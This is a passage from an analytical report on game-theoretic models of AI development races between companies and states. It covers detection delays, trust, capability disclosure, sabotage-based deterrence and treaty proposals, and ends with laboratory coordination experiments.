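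Rivalry can still prolong the danger. In one of their examples, the companies split a prize that grows as their technology advances. A company whose rival had made no progress would stop after 1.9 years, but two rivals with equally advanced technology may continue for 3.5 years.

### What slow detection changes

Now suppose that news of a stop reaches the rival only after a random delay. The news arrives at rate ω, so the average delay is 1/ω. Until it arrives, the rival keeps advancing, so the company that stopped loses ground and still faces the danger the rival creates.

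Fudenberg and Koh work through a case in which both companies would stop immediately if each could see the other. The discount rate r is 0.1 and λ is 1. Profits grow at a rate α = 0.5 with a company's own progress and shrink at a rate β = 0.25 with its rival's. If the unit of time is a year, a continuing race lasts one year on average before disaster strikes. The values below are multiples of a company's current annual profit, for an average delay of four years (ω = 0.25):

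| What happens | Formula | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Both stop now | 1/r | 10 |
| Both race forever | 1/(r + λ − α + β) | 1.18 |
| The company stops and its rival never does | u = 1/(r + λ + β) | 0.74 |
| The company stops first and its rival stops on hearing of it | u + ω(1/r − u)/(ω + r + λ + β) | 2.19 |
| The rival stops now and the company races until it hears of it | (r + ω)/[r(ω + r + λ − α)] | 4.12 |

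Stopping first is worth 2.19 and racing forever 1.18, so a company would rather stop than race on against a rational rival. That changes if news travels slowly enough. Racing forever becomes an equilibrium when ω is below

rα/(λ − α + β),

which is 1/15 here, or an average delay of 15 years. A company that expects its rival to race until it hears otherwise then does best to race as well. Both stopping at once is still an equilibrium, so slow detection brings back the two possible outcomes of the trust dilemma.

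With a fifteen-year delay and disaster likely within one year, the rival has only a one in sixteen chance of hearing about the stop before disaster strikes. Stopping is still as good as racing because the race is worth so little. The news must reach the rival sooner if companies are less patient or gain more from their own progress, and it can arrive later if the technology is more dangerous.

If news travels faster than the limit, both companies eventually stop in every equilibrium of this example. Each would prefer to stop second, since that company keeps a small lead, so both may hold out for a while. Once detection is fast, however, the expected overrun shrinks roughly in proportion to the delay.

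### Doubt about whether the rival will ever stop

So far each company has been certain that its rival is rational. Suppose instead that each assigns probability p to its rival being rational and 1 − p to its rival being a "crazy type" that will never stop. Schelling's irrational attackers and the committed racers in Baliga and Sjöström's model had much the same role.

Rational companies can now stop in two ways. They can both stop at a moment each expects, or one can stop first and hope the other follows.

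Stopping together requires each company to resist waiting for proof. A company that waits gives up some safety if its rival is rational, but avoids falling behind if its rival is crazy. Stopping together is better when the odds that the rival is rational, p/(1 − p), are at least

(racing forever − unanswered stop) / (both stop now − waiting for news).

Stopping first is better than racing forever when the odds are at least

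(racing forever − unanswered stop) / (answered stop − racing forever).

With the values in the table, these odds are 0.074 and 0.43, which correspond to p of about 7 and 30 percent. They divide trust into three zones:

| Chance that the rival is rational | Equilibria with a four-year delay |
|---|---|
| Low: below 7% | Both race until disaster |
| Intermediate: 7% to 30% | Rational companies stop at once, or both race until disaster |
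| High: above 30% | Two rational companies rarely race forever, if trust is well above 30% |

In the high zone, the chance that two rational companies never stop is at most the square of the ratio of the required odds to the actual odds. This upper bound is 19 percent if p is one half and about 1 percent if p is 80 percent.

The required trust is as low as 7 percent because racing in this case is close to suicidal. If λ were 0.6 instead of 1, stopping together would require trust of 34 percent. Stopping doesn't make a company safe from a crazy rival, whose progress will eventually cause the disaster anyway. If p is 7 percent for each company, both are rational in fewer than 1 in 200 cases.

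### When faster detection makes stopping harder

Better monitoring makes it more attractive to stop first, because the rival follows sooner. It also makes waiting more attractive, because a company that waits for proof gets it sooner and runs less risk in the meantime. Because of this second effect, an improvement in monitoring can undo an arrangement to stop together and still not be enough for anyone to stop first.

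Fudenberg and Koh illustrate this with odds of 0.09, or p of about 8 percent. The figures below weight each course of action by the chance that the rival is rational:

| Average delay | Stop together | Wait for news | Stop first | Race forever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 years | 1.51 | 1.42 | 0.86 | 1.18 |
| 1 year | 1.51 | 1.65 | 1.07 | 1.18 |
| 6 months | 1.51 | 1.75 | 1.20 | 1.18 |

With a four-year detection delay, a company that expects its rival to stop now does best to stop too. With a one-year delay, it would rather wait. So would its rival, so the two no longer stop together. Neither will stop first, because stopping first is worth 1.07 and racing is worth 1.18, so both race until disaster. With a six-month delay, stopping first is worth more than racing. As the delay shortens, early stopping becomes impossible below about 2.3 years and possible again at just under seven months.

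It returns, though not very reliably, in a different form in which one company leads and the other follows. With a six-month detection delay, the chance that two rational companies never stop could still be as high as 90 percent under the theorem. Even with instant detection, it could be as high as 30 percent because trust is so low.

The reversal also occurs only in a narrow range of trust, from about 7 to 12 percent in this example, or 34 to 42 percent with λ at 0.6. A pair with 40 percent trust would lose early stopping only for delays between about 2.2 and 2.7 years. This is not a reason to oppose monitoring, but modest improvements in monitoring can help less than expected if trust is low, and penalties or other costly signals that raise trust may have to come first.

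### Systems that stay inside the laboratory

A rival may notice a new system only when its developer deploys it. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh add a fixed lag, L, between building a system and deploying it. A company that secretly races while its rival paces itself gains a lead of L(1 − g) before the rival can react, where g is again the speed of safety knowledge and 1 is full speed. The rival can then race too, but it can't close the gap.

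If the danger is low, the companies can't sustain pacing at any detection lag L, and if it is high enough, they can sustain it at every lag. Between these extremes, they can sustain pacing only if L is no longer than a cutoff. At the cutoff, secretly racing is worth as much as continuing to pace.

As an illustration, let r be 0.1, α 0.5, β 0.45 and g 0.5, and let the risk of disaster be constant whenever deployed systems are ahead of safety knowledge. The formulas then give these limits:

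| Annual rate of disaster when ahead of safety | Longest lag that allows pacing |
|---|---|
| Below 2.5% | None |
| 3% | 3.5 months |
| 5% | 16 months |
| 10% | 3.8 years |
| 25% or more | Any |

Racing remains an equilibrium at every lag, so a short lag makes pacing possible without ensuring it.

The model assumes that a system produces neither profit nor danger until its developer deploys it. This probably understates the problem for AI, because a laboratory can use an unreleased system to speed up its own research, which would make its hidden lead grow faster than L(1 − g). The delay between building a system and releasing it can be substantial. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), charts that Anthropic published in December 2026 included unreleased internal models from August, September and November. The November model scored well above the company's best public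 model.

Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside a company could shorten the lag. Anthropic has offered to admit such evaluators, and concedes in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that the world can't currently see what happens inside AI laboratories. But evaluators can't always share what they learn. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators could publish their main conclusions, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence they had found most informative. It said it wanted to withhold information that could help other developers move faster. A rival therefore has to trust the evaluator's judgement, which is harder for a foreign government than for a domestic company.

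### When knowing a rival's strength adds danger

Openness looks much less attractive in an older model from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team starts with a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI is safe with a probability equal to the team's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster.

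A safe win is worth 1 and a disaster 0. If another team wins safely, a team gets 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between them. A high μ means that skill matters more than cutting corners. For two teams, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Enmity e | Range of skill μ | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
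| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

The race is always safest when teams know neither capability, because a team that doesn't know whether it is strong or weak has no particular reason to gamble. A team that knows only its own capability gambles when it is weak, so a risky team wins only if both are weak. When the teams know both capabilities, the stronger one cuts corners whenever the other is close behind, however strong both are. Two strong teams are much more likely to be close in capability than two random teams are to both be weak, which explains the large gap in the third row.

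These results depend heavily on the rule that the highest score always wins. Under that rule, a tiny sacrifice of safety can decide a contest between two close teams. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, relax the rule in a model of two states. The state with the better performance is more likely to win but not certain to, and a parameter m measures how decisive a lead is. In their main example, where capabilities range from 0 to 1.44 and enmity is 0.9, the race is safer when states know both capabilities than when each knows only its own, as long as m is below 6. At m = 6, a lead of 0.1 gives a state a 65 percent chance of winning.

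In their model, revealing capabilities reduces competition between states that turn out to be far apart and intensifies it between states that turn out to be close. When the outcome depends heavily on luck, cutting corners gains a state little even in a close race, so the calming effect is stronger. They infer that openness helps most early in a technology's development, when nobody knows which approach will work. They also find that the race is more dangerous if the eventual loser's carelessness can cause a disaster too.

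Their historical examples are less convincing. In 1957 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted that factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States built rapidly, and by 1961 had 40 long-range missiles to the Soviet Union's 4. Emery-Xu and colleagues treat this as a case of a state racing because it privately feared it was weak, and suggest that proof of a large Soviet lead might have prevented the build-up. But the Soviet Union had no such lead. Accurate information would have shown the Americans a much closer contest, which the model treats as dangerous when capabilities are public.

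"Capability" also means different things in these models. For Armstrong and colleagues and Emery-Xu and colleagues, it is a fixed strength that each side starts with, so learning about it shows only how close the contest is. In the deployment-lag model, it is the sum of past choices, so observing it reveals whether a rival has kept its word. Information about actions therefore helps pacing in that model. It also helps in *Racing to Ruin*, except in the narrow range where waiting becomes too tempting. Information about intentions helps in *Racing to Ruin* if it shows that the rival would stop, and does harm if it shows that the rival wouldn't. Information about fixed strengths helps when small leads aren't decisive. An inspector who could certify that a project had stopped would provide the most useful kind of information, as long as the inspector didn't also reveal how advanced the project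 was, which is the most dangerous kind.

### How badly outsiders estimate capabilities

Outsiders often judge an AI programme by the computing power it uses, since large data centres are hard to hide. In December 2026, Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish said that people generally overestimated how much computing power the company used to train its Claude models. Most of that year's models took fewer than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). McCandlish attributed much of the recent progress to better algorithms and said that laboratories usually keep such figures secret for competitive reasons.

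Observers who overestimate how much computing power a lab used also underestimate its efficiency. If Anthropic reached the frontier with less computing power than others assumed, a rival with fewer chips might get there too, once it had comparable algorithms. The United States' lead over China could then be smaller than chip counts suggest. In the models of fixed capabilities, both sides become less careful when they discover that the race is closer than it looked.

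*backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), on the forum LessWrong, also called the disclosure bad news for international agreements that rely on monitoring computing power, because a hidden project might need fewer chips than inspectors are looking for. A reply pointed out that Anthropic's statement covers most of its models, so the largest may have used more. That weakens the concern, but an agreement has to detect even the most efficient secret project.

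Other measures have gaps too. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that laboratories agree on limits based partly on *pretraining loss*, a measure of how well a model predicts text after its first stage of training. In response, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, but noted that the measure leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches a model to solve problems and write code. Two models with the same loss could therefore have very different capabilities.

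### Applying the models to states

Fudenberg and Koh say that the model in *Racing to Ruin* may also apply to countries such as the United States and China. It would apply only if each government controlled every frontier developer on its territory. If one laboratory carried on, the country wouldn't have stopped in the model's sense, even if its government sincerely wanted to stop.

Stopping would also have to be hard to reverse. A government that closes a project can reopen it unless it has dismantled the data centres or given up control of the chips. Fudenberg and Koh note that their limit on the race no longer holds if companies can restart, because threats to resume can support a longer race. Such threats can also support an earlier stop, so reversibility isn't necessarily bad for restraint.

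Fear of the danger might not stop a race if the danger would continue after development ends, because spies could steal existing systems or governments could keep using them in dangerous ways. A state would then weigh its gain from continuing against only the added danger, since it would bear the existing danger either way. A severe but constant risk would never stop such a race, and a higher background risk could even prolong it, because states would have less of a future to protect.

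The losses from being left behind would also have to build gradually. In the example, a company that stops alone still earns 0.74 times its annual profit before disaster strikes. A state that stops alone might instead fear conquest. If S, the payoff from an unanswered stop, were −5 and nothing else changed, stopping together with a four-year detection delay would require at least 51 percent trust instead of 7 percent. S matters here because neither side can rule out a rival that never stops.

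Restraint can also fail, as in Roussel and colleagues' model, if one government thinks the danger is much smaller than the other does. With α at 0.5, a government that estimated λ at 0.4 would keep racing even after it saw its rival stop. It would look like the crazy type to its rival, although it was acting rationally on its own estimate. Evidence about the danger might change its mind, but better monitoring would not.

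## From racing to sabotage or attack

Besides holding back or racing, a government that can't persuade its rival to stop can act against the rival's project through cyberattacks, covert sabotage or, at the extreme, a military strike.

Racing harder speeds up a state's own programme and makes it more likely to win, which raises its F and lowers the rival's S. Sabotage slows the rival's programme instead. A restrained state that can disrupt a racer's project can do better than its old S, and the racer may not get F. If both sides race and sabotage each other, M falls because each loses part of what it builds.

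Sabotage can be preemptive, if a state expects its rival to strike at any moment. More often it would be preventive, because the state fears what the rival could do once its project succeeds. Suppose a trailing state values lasting restraint at 10 but sees a 40 percent chance that its rival will gain a decisive lead next year, an outcome it values at 0. Waiting then has an expected value of 6. If sabotage is worth 7 after allowing for the risk of retaliation, the state does better to act now, even if it is certain the rival plans no attack this year. It would wait only if it put the chance of a decisive lead below 30 percent.

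Katzke and Futerman argue that a state with this fear would act before its rival finished, because a superintelligence that could disable the state's nuclear deterrent would permanently end its security, while attacking data centres or chip factories might lead only to a limited war. They see three ways a state could race without much risk of provoking such an attack. Its rivals might not understand what superintelligence would mean, but the case for racing assumes that they do. The state might keep its project secret, which is probably impossible at the necessary scale. Or its rivals might expect to win the race themselves, but then the state can't be sure of winning either.

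### The proposal to deter racing with sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that this danger could keep the peace. Dan Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt is a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang is a businessman who ran a newspaper advertisement in January 2025 urging President Trump to win the AI war.

*Superintelligence Strategy* describes a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A state that tries to dominate others through AI threatens their survival, which gives them reason to disrupt its project. They could probably succeed, because large AI projects are hard to protect. A state that expects to be sabotaged therefore has little to gain from trying to dominate the others.

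Hendrycks and colleagues consider this the default situation between AI powers, but not yet a stable one. They think stability requires each state to know that the others are ready to act, and that the others know it is ready too. They also want states to agree on how a confrontation would escalate, build data centres far from cities, and let rivals see some of what happens inside those centres. They regard the standoff as temporary. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply to critics by arguing that capable states would be drawn to sabotage anyway, and that such measures could turn the impulse into deterrence.

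The threat has to satisfy the condition for peace under private doubts, V > F + M − S. The numbers below are illustrative and don't come from any of these proposals. They start from the first section's trust dilemma, with V = 10.

| Situation | F | M | S | V needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No sabotage | 8 | 4 | 0 | 12 |
| A restrained state can stop a lone racer | 6 | 4 | 2 | 8 |
| A racer can disable its rival first | 6 | 3 | −5 | 14 |

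In the middle row, a restrained state has a 40 percent chance of stopping a lone racer. If it succeeds, the racer gets 3 instead of 8 and the restrained state gets 5 instead of 0. The threat lowers F and raises S, so two states that would have raced now hold back. With these payoffs, any chance above 20 percent is enough to make them hold back.

In the last row, the racer uses the same methods to disable its rival's project and the rival's means of responding. F and M are both lower than without sabotage, so racing is less rewarding. But S has fallen much further, so the fear of waiting outweighs the benefit of a lower F.

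MAIM therefore depends on which assets are vulnerable. AI projects must remain vulnerable to disruption, while each state's means of disrupting them must survive a first move by the other side, as Wohlstetter wanted American bombers to do.

Where deterrence rests on sabotage, a project that nobody can disrupt is a threat to others. This conflicts with ordinary security advice. Karl Mueller, for example, favours making AI projects more resilient because resilience poses little threat to others (in Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025, *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House). *Against racing to AGI* (2025) supports deterrence over racing but warns that better defences could make covert sabotage infeasible. States would then have only missile strikes left to threaten, which would be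 dangerously unstable.

Hendrycks and colleagues want data centres away from cities so that an attack on one need not start a wider war. Mueller notes that a government can make its threats of retaliation more believable by putting likely targets near civilians. Sites near cities make it riskier to attack anyone, including a racer, so a racer is easier to stop if its sites are remote.

### When to carry out the threat

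Unlike nuclear retaliation, which follows an attack, sabotage has to come before the rival succeeds, so the saboteur must judge how close the rival is. Arnold (2025) argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* that this judgment is harder than the proposal assumes.

Mistakes lower V, because even restrained states may come under attack. Suppose that a mistaken attack starts a conflict worth 0 to both sides. Let b be the chance that this happens while both hold back, and d the chance that a restrained state stops a real racer. In the example, V falls to 10 − 10b and F + M − S is 12 − 10d, so restraint survives only if

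**d − b > 0.2.**

States that would stop 40 percent of real racers must therefore keep the chance of a mistaken attack below 20 percent. Schelling's radar operators faced the same trade-off between missed attacks and false alarms. Better inspections help by raising d without raising b.

The threat must also be worth carrying out. Tan gives a formula for nuclear first strikes, and the same arithmetic applies to sabotage. An attack pays only if the prize is larger than

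(cost of attacking + chance of failure × damage from retaliation) / chance of success.

If an attack costs 10 and has an 80 percent chance of success, and retaliation after a failure would do damage of 200, the prize must exceed 62.5 for the attack to be worthwhile. With damage of 2,000, the threshold rises to 512.5. A state that can threaten severe retaliation can therefore deter the sabotage meant to stop its bid for dominance.

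Mueller thinks nuclear arsenals may discourage large attacks on AI infrastructure but doubts that they would deter small or deniable ones. Retaliation in kind might not deter a trailing state either, because that state could gain from an exchange in which both sides lose AI capacity but the leader loses more. However, if China planned to let the United States go first and then make better use of the technology, it might have no wish to sabotage American projects and would have more reason to spy on them.

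Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, doubts that the threat would bring stability. The condition above suggests a narrower conclusion, that the threat can work when states can recognise a racer, stop it without unacceptable losses and survive a first move by the other side, though none of these is certain today.

### Sabotage without deterrence

In the RAND paper by Root, published in June 2026, sabotage happens but does not deter anyone. The United States and China would have the highest economic growth if they cooperated. In the one-shot version, however, each country does better by sabotaging, whatever the other does, so both sabotage.

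MAIM requires sabotage to depend on the rival's behaviour. If a state would sabotage a restrained rival as readily as a racer, the threat lowers V along with F and gives the rival no reason to hold back. Mutual sabotage would then damage both sides without restraining either.

Root then adds to the game "wonder weapons" that might follow an AGI breakthrough, lets the two countries play repeatedly, and allows preemptive strikes. Each change makes the competition less stable. The result for repeated play is surprising because the chance to punish a rival later often supports cooperation. It suggests that two governments won't necessarily settle into restraint just because they keep dealing with each other.

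His last version adds risks that build up, such as misuse, loss of control and the spread of dangerous systems. These could create conditions for cooperation, as a large enough shared loss did in the earlier RAND model.

### A treaty backed by sabotage

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit known for its scenario *AI 2027*, proposed a treaty that would rely on a similar threat. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the group wants to delay superintelligence until 2040 by slowing research, making laboratories more transparent and spreading power across more companies and countries. In its announcement of *AI 2040*, the group calls the scenario a recommendation rather than a prediction. In the scenario, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 without decisive action by the American and Chinese governments.

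*A short summary of AI 2040* describes a plan that tries to keep AI progress reversible, partly through "Mutually Assured Compute Destruction", the idea that the two sides would lose the computing power they had built up under the deal if it collapsed.

Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* explains why the plan needs this. The world would keep adding chips during the slowdown while holding back other kinds of progress. If the deal then broke down, those chips would make the race to superintelligence much faster than if there had never been a deal. The stockpile raises the payoff F, because a cheat could leap ahead, and lowers the payoff S, because its rival would have little time to respond. Destroying the chips would remove both effects.

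How much this matters depends on how dangerous AI would be without the plan. Forethought points out that if a rapid takeoff were coming anyway and was 99 percent likely to cause extinction, speeding it up a hundredfold could hardly make things worse. If the risk without a deal were 10 percent, and a shortage of chips would have prevented a rapid takeoff, the stockpile could make things much worse. One commenter on the announcement preferred restricting the supply of chips and letting algorithms improve, which would leave a smaller stockpile.

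A treaty could make sabotage by mistake less likely, because both sides would have agreed in advance on what counts as a violation. But the threat of sabotage works only against chips that a rival can find. Another commenter asked what would happen if researchers discovered a way to build superintelligence with very little computing power. If both governments knew the method, each could use it without the other noticing. The treaty would then hold only if each feared losing control enough to stop even if its rival might not, which in the notation used here means that S would have to be higher than M.

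In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the plan's authors, argued that superintelligence is probably a few years away. If so, governments have little time to negotiate a treaty and build the means to enforce it.

### When a large lead calms both sides

In Chassang and Padro i Miquel's model, a large military advantage can make peace easier because moving first changes little for either side. An AI lead could work the same way. Suppose the leader has V = 10, F = 9, M = 8 and S = 7.5, and the laggard has V = 5, F = 3, M = 2 and S = 1.5. The product of their losses from abandoning peace is 1 × 2 = 2, far above the product of their preemptive incentives, 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so both hold back.

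Both sides stop being calm if the lead becomes decisive. If superintelligence would let the leader dominate everyone else, the leader's F might rise to 12, and it would move even against a rival it trusted. The laggard may also expect the leader to exploit its advantage eventually. If that lowers the laggard's V from 5 to 2, it does better to sabotage the leader now for a payoff of 3. A lead therefore calms both sides only if the leader gains little by using it and the laggard can accept the result.

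*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) estimates when a lead would tempt a state to break an agreement. If winning the race is worth 1.5 times as much as cooperation, and the chance of catastrophe is 10 percent, a state gains from breaking the agreement only if it is at least 74 percent sure of winning. That figure fits a calculation in which losing is worth nothing, since 0.74 × 0.9 × 1.5 is about 1, the value of cooperation. If winning is worth twice as much as cooperation, the threshold falls to 56 percent by the same calculation. Evenly matched states would keep the agreement in either case, but a state confident in its lead might break it.

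In the Perry World House and RAND collection, James Fearon doubts that AI can give any state a decisive lead over a nuclear power. To escape retaliation, an attacker would have to destroy every hidden submarine, mobile launcher and bomber at once, with a plan it could never test in full. The defender could add decoys, move its weapons at random or find other ways to deliver them. North Korea has about 2 percent of China's population and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion.

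If Fearon is right, nuclear weapons limit what a leader can gain and what a laggard can lose, so neither has much reason for a preventive attack. Katzke and Futerman reach the opposite conclusion because they accept, for the sake of argument, that superintelligence would defeat nuclear deterrence. Much of the case for sabotage depends on whether it would, which is a technical question.

Leaders' beliefs about how AGI would affect national power may matter more than its actual effect. Mueller advises a government that is ahead not to exaggerate how much power AGI could give it, since this might frighten a rival into attacking. He concedes that companies have strong reasons to exaggerate, because bold claims attract investors.

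Fearon also thinks a planned first strike is less likely than a war that starts from mutual fear in an intense crisis. Even a small improvement in one side's ability to destroy the other's weapons could add to that fear. But AI might make each side more reluctant to start a war if it left both unsure whether an enemy had penetrated their military computers.

### The uncertain years or the race itself

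The collection includes different views about when the danger is greatest. Sarah Kreps thinks it is greatest in the period before AGI, when governments can't tell what their rivals have or intend. She starts from Jervis's security dilemma, in which states that can't distinguish defensive from offensive preparations assume the worst. A faster race would shorten this period if rivals could observe its progress. AGI might then help governments foresee how others would react in a crisis.

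Miles Brundage thinks the race itself is the problem, because competitors cut corners. He writes that companies sometimes held models back for many months before release, but by 2025 outside testers often had only days or weeks. He also fears that automated military systems could escalate a clash before humans understood it, and that a state might attack a rival to stop it from gaining a capability the state finds intolerable. He calls such an attack preemptive, though in this report's terms it would be preventive.

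Kreps put full AGI 15 to 30 years away, which would mean a long period of uncertainty. But Brundage expected computers to do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people by the end of 2027.

Uncertainty can also restrain the country in the lead. In the same collection, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe expect only short gaps between the major powers and a lot of doubt about how long any lead would last. They think this doubt would discourage dramatic moves. It may well restrain a leading country that can't be sure of winning, but a country that is behind and can't rule out a decisive defeat might react as Kreps fears.

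Kreps's remedy depends more on openness than on speed, but public information about AI can start a race as well as prevent one. She recognises that openness creates its own prisoner's dilemma, since a state that reveals its progress while its rival hides its own may fall behind.

Faster development also makes concealment more dangerous. In Fudenberg and Koh's model of hidden systems, a cheat's lead depends on how far it can advance before its rival notices. If development becomes twice as fast and detection takes as long as before, the hidden lead is at least twice as large. Faster development would therefore reduce the danger Kreps describes only if detection improved at least as quickly.

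Brundage wants governments to agree on safety and security standards, check compliance and penalise violations, first by restricting access to chips and in extreme cases by threatening force. He distinguishes this from a surprise attack because states would know the rules in advance. Vaynman and Volpe doubt that inspectors could check limits on AI without exposing military and commercial secrets. They propose instead that leading states and companies form a "cartel" that would keep military AI visibly distinct from civilian AI, for example by requiring separate hardware. This separation could make some weapons easier to monitor, but it would do little about a civilian laboratory close to superintelligence, which is the project a rival would most want to stop.

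## Laboratory experiments on coordination, preemption and AI races

Economists and psychologists have tested some of the models' predictions about how people behave when a good outcome requires trusting someone who may have doubts of their own. They paid volunteers to play games similar to those in the models.

### Where people put their cutoffs

In *Speculative Attacks and Financial Architecture*, Heinemann, Nagel and Ockenfels (2002) had 345 students in Frankfurt and Barcelona play a version of Morris and Shin's currency game in groups of 15. Each student chose between a safe option and a risky one. The safe option paid a guaranteed 20 points in half of the rounds and 50 in the other half. The risky option paid Y points if enough others chose it too, and nothing otherwise. Y was a random number between 10 and 90, and a higher Y reduced the number of players needed.

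In the original story, the risky option is an attack on a currency, but it has the same incentives as restraint. V is Y, S is 0, and F and M both equal the safe payoff. In about half of the sessions, all the students saw Y. In the rest, each student saw only a private signal within 10 points of Y. The students made ten choices in each of 16 rounds and learned the results after every round.

Almost all the students used cutoffs. In 92 percent of cases, a student's ten choices fitted a single cutoff and included no choice that was worse than the alternative whatever the others did. About 11 of the 15 players in a group behaved this way in the first round, and at least 13 did by the end.

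The cutoffs were not always where the theory puts them. The table gives the average value of Y above which enough students took the risk for it to pay off:

| Safe payoff | Players needed when Y is 50 | Best cutoff for the group | Predicted, private signals | Observed, private signals | Observed, Y public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5 | 20 | 32.4 | 29.4 | 26.6 |
| 20 | 8 | 20 | 41.8 | 44.2 | 40.5 |
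| 50 | 5 | 50 | 61.0 | 52.8 | 51.6 |
| 50 | 8 | 50 | 66.0 | 54.7 | 52.8 |

The prediction is close when the safe payoff is 20, but the students cooperated much more than predicted when it was 50. A student who gives up a certain 50 points for a chance of 54.7 needs to be at least 91 percent sure that enough others will do the same. These students were that sure, and they were usually right.

Public information lowered the cutoff by only about 2.5 points, which made cooperation slightly more common. Groups did not differ more from each other in the sessions with public information, even though the theory allows many outcomes when everyone sees Y. *The Theory of Global Games on Test* (Heinemann, Nagel and Ockenfels, 2004), the published version of the study, concludes that changes in the payoffs moved behaviour in the direction the theory predicts, even where its exact cutoffs were wrong.

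A group's past also affected its cutoffs. Groups that started with a safe payoff of 50 and then moved to 20 used cutoffs about 5 points lower at 20 than groups that started there. Heinemann and colleagues suggest that these students had seen each other cooperate at values only just above the safe payoff and trusted the group more afterwards. They also cite experiments by Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil, in which pairs reached the best outcome even under unfavourable conditions, while groups of 14 to 16 did so only after cooperating successfully in an easier version.

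### Learning to stop trusting

*Equilibrium selection through incomplete information in coordination games* (Cabrales, Nagel and Armenter, 2007) tested the two-player theory with 176 students in Barcelona. Each player chooses between a safe option that pays X and a joint option that pays 80 if both choose it and 0 to a player who chooses it alone. X is 50, 60, 70, 80 or 90, with equal probability. In the usual notation, V is 80, F and M are X, and S is 0.

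In the sessions with private signals, each player saw one of five letters instead of X. The best letter meant that X was 80 or 90, so the safe option was worth 86 on average and no rational player would refuse it. The middle letter meant that X was 70 on average and that there was a one in three chance that the other player had one of the two best letters and would therefore play safe. The joint option was then worth at most 53. Repeating this reasoning twice more rules out the joint option even at the worst letter, where X averages 54. The theory therefore predicts that everyone always plays safe, although two players with the worst letter would each get 80 by cooperating.

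In the first five rounds, students with the worst letter cooperated about as often as students who knew that X was 50. After about 30 rounds the two groups' cooperation rates had diverged, and in the last few rounds only 12 percent of those with the worst letter still cooperated. Their written comments gave no sign that they had worked through the elimination argument. They seem to have stopped choosing the joint option after trying it and receiving nothing.

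To test this explanation, Cabrales and colleagues ran a second version with smaller differences between the payoffs. When X is 50 in the first version, a player gains 30 by cooperating with a cooperator and loses 50 by cooperating with someone who plays safe. In the matching case of the second version, the gain is 12 and the loss is 20. The tipping point is 37.5 percent in both, so the theory predicts the same behaviour. But players lose less from a mistake in the second version and learn less from experience.

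After 50 rounds with private signals, only four of the eight groups in the second version had settled on safe play at the worst letter. Two groups always cooperated at that letter, and the other two did so about 60 and 66 percent of the time. So the noise in the signals selected one outcome only when the players had many rounds to learn and lost enough from each mistake.

The tipping point is still a useful guide to how often people cooperate. *Coordination with Cognitive Noise* (Frydman and Nunnari, 2025) cites stag hunt experiments by Dal Bó and colleagues in which raising the tipping point led to substantially more cooperation.

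### Better signals make people bolder

In the theory, a player whose signal is at the cutoff believes the other player is about equally likely to choose either action, however accurate the signals are. Szkup and Trevino found in *Sentiments, strategic uncertainty, and information structures in coordination games* that people do not think this way. They gave pairs of players in three groups signals whose errors had a standard deviation of 1, 10 or 20, and showed a fourth group the true value.

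As signals became more accurate, players' cutoffs moved towards the outcome that was best for both players, not towards the risk-dominant outcome as theory predicts. Players cooperated less when signals were poor. Szkup and Trevino also asked players what they expected. On average, players judged the true value well, especially with accurate signals, but they were too optimistic about the other player when signals were accurate and too pessimistic when signals were poor. Greater certainty about the true value seems to have made players more confident in each other.

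Limited reasoning might produce a similar pattern, because a player who stops after a few rounds of elimination rules out less cooperation when signals are accurate. Heinemann and colleagues cite other experiments in which people rarely reason through more than three levels of beliefs about beliefs. If officials reason like these players, better intelligence about the value of restraint would encourage restraint more than the theory implies.

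How people weigh public and private information is less clear. According to Cabrales and colleagues, Cornand (2006) added a public signal to the 15-player game and found that players relied on it more than on their private signals, as one would expect if they cared about what others had seen. But Szkup and Trevino (2025), in *Biases in Information Choice and its Use*, find that people rely too heavily on private information when they face another player, though not when they decide alone. This suggests that public news might have less influence than the publicity multiplier implies.

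Frydman and Nunnari propose that public and private information often have similar effects because people perceive numbers imprecisely, much as they perceive weights. Someone who sees "64" on a screen can read it correctly but has only a fuzzy sense of how it compares with a threshold. Two players who see the same number may therefore judge it differently, and each can suspect this.

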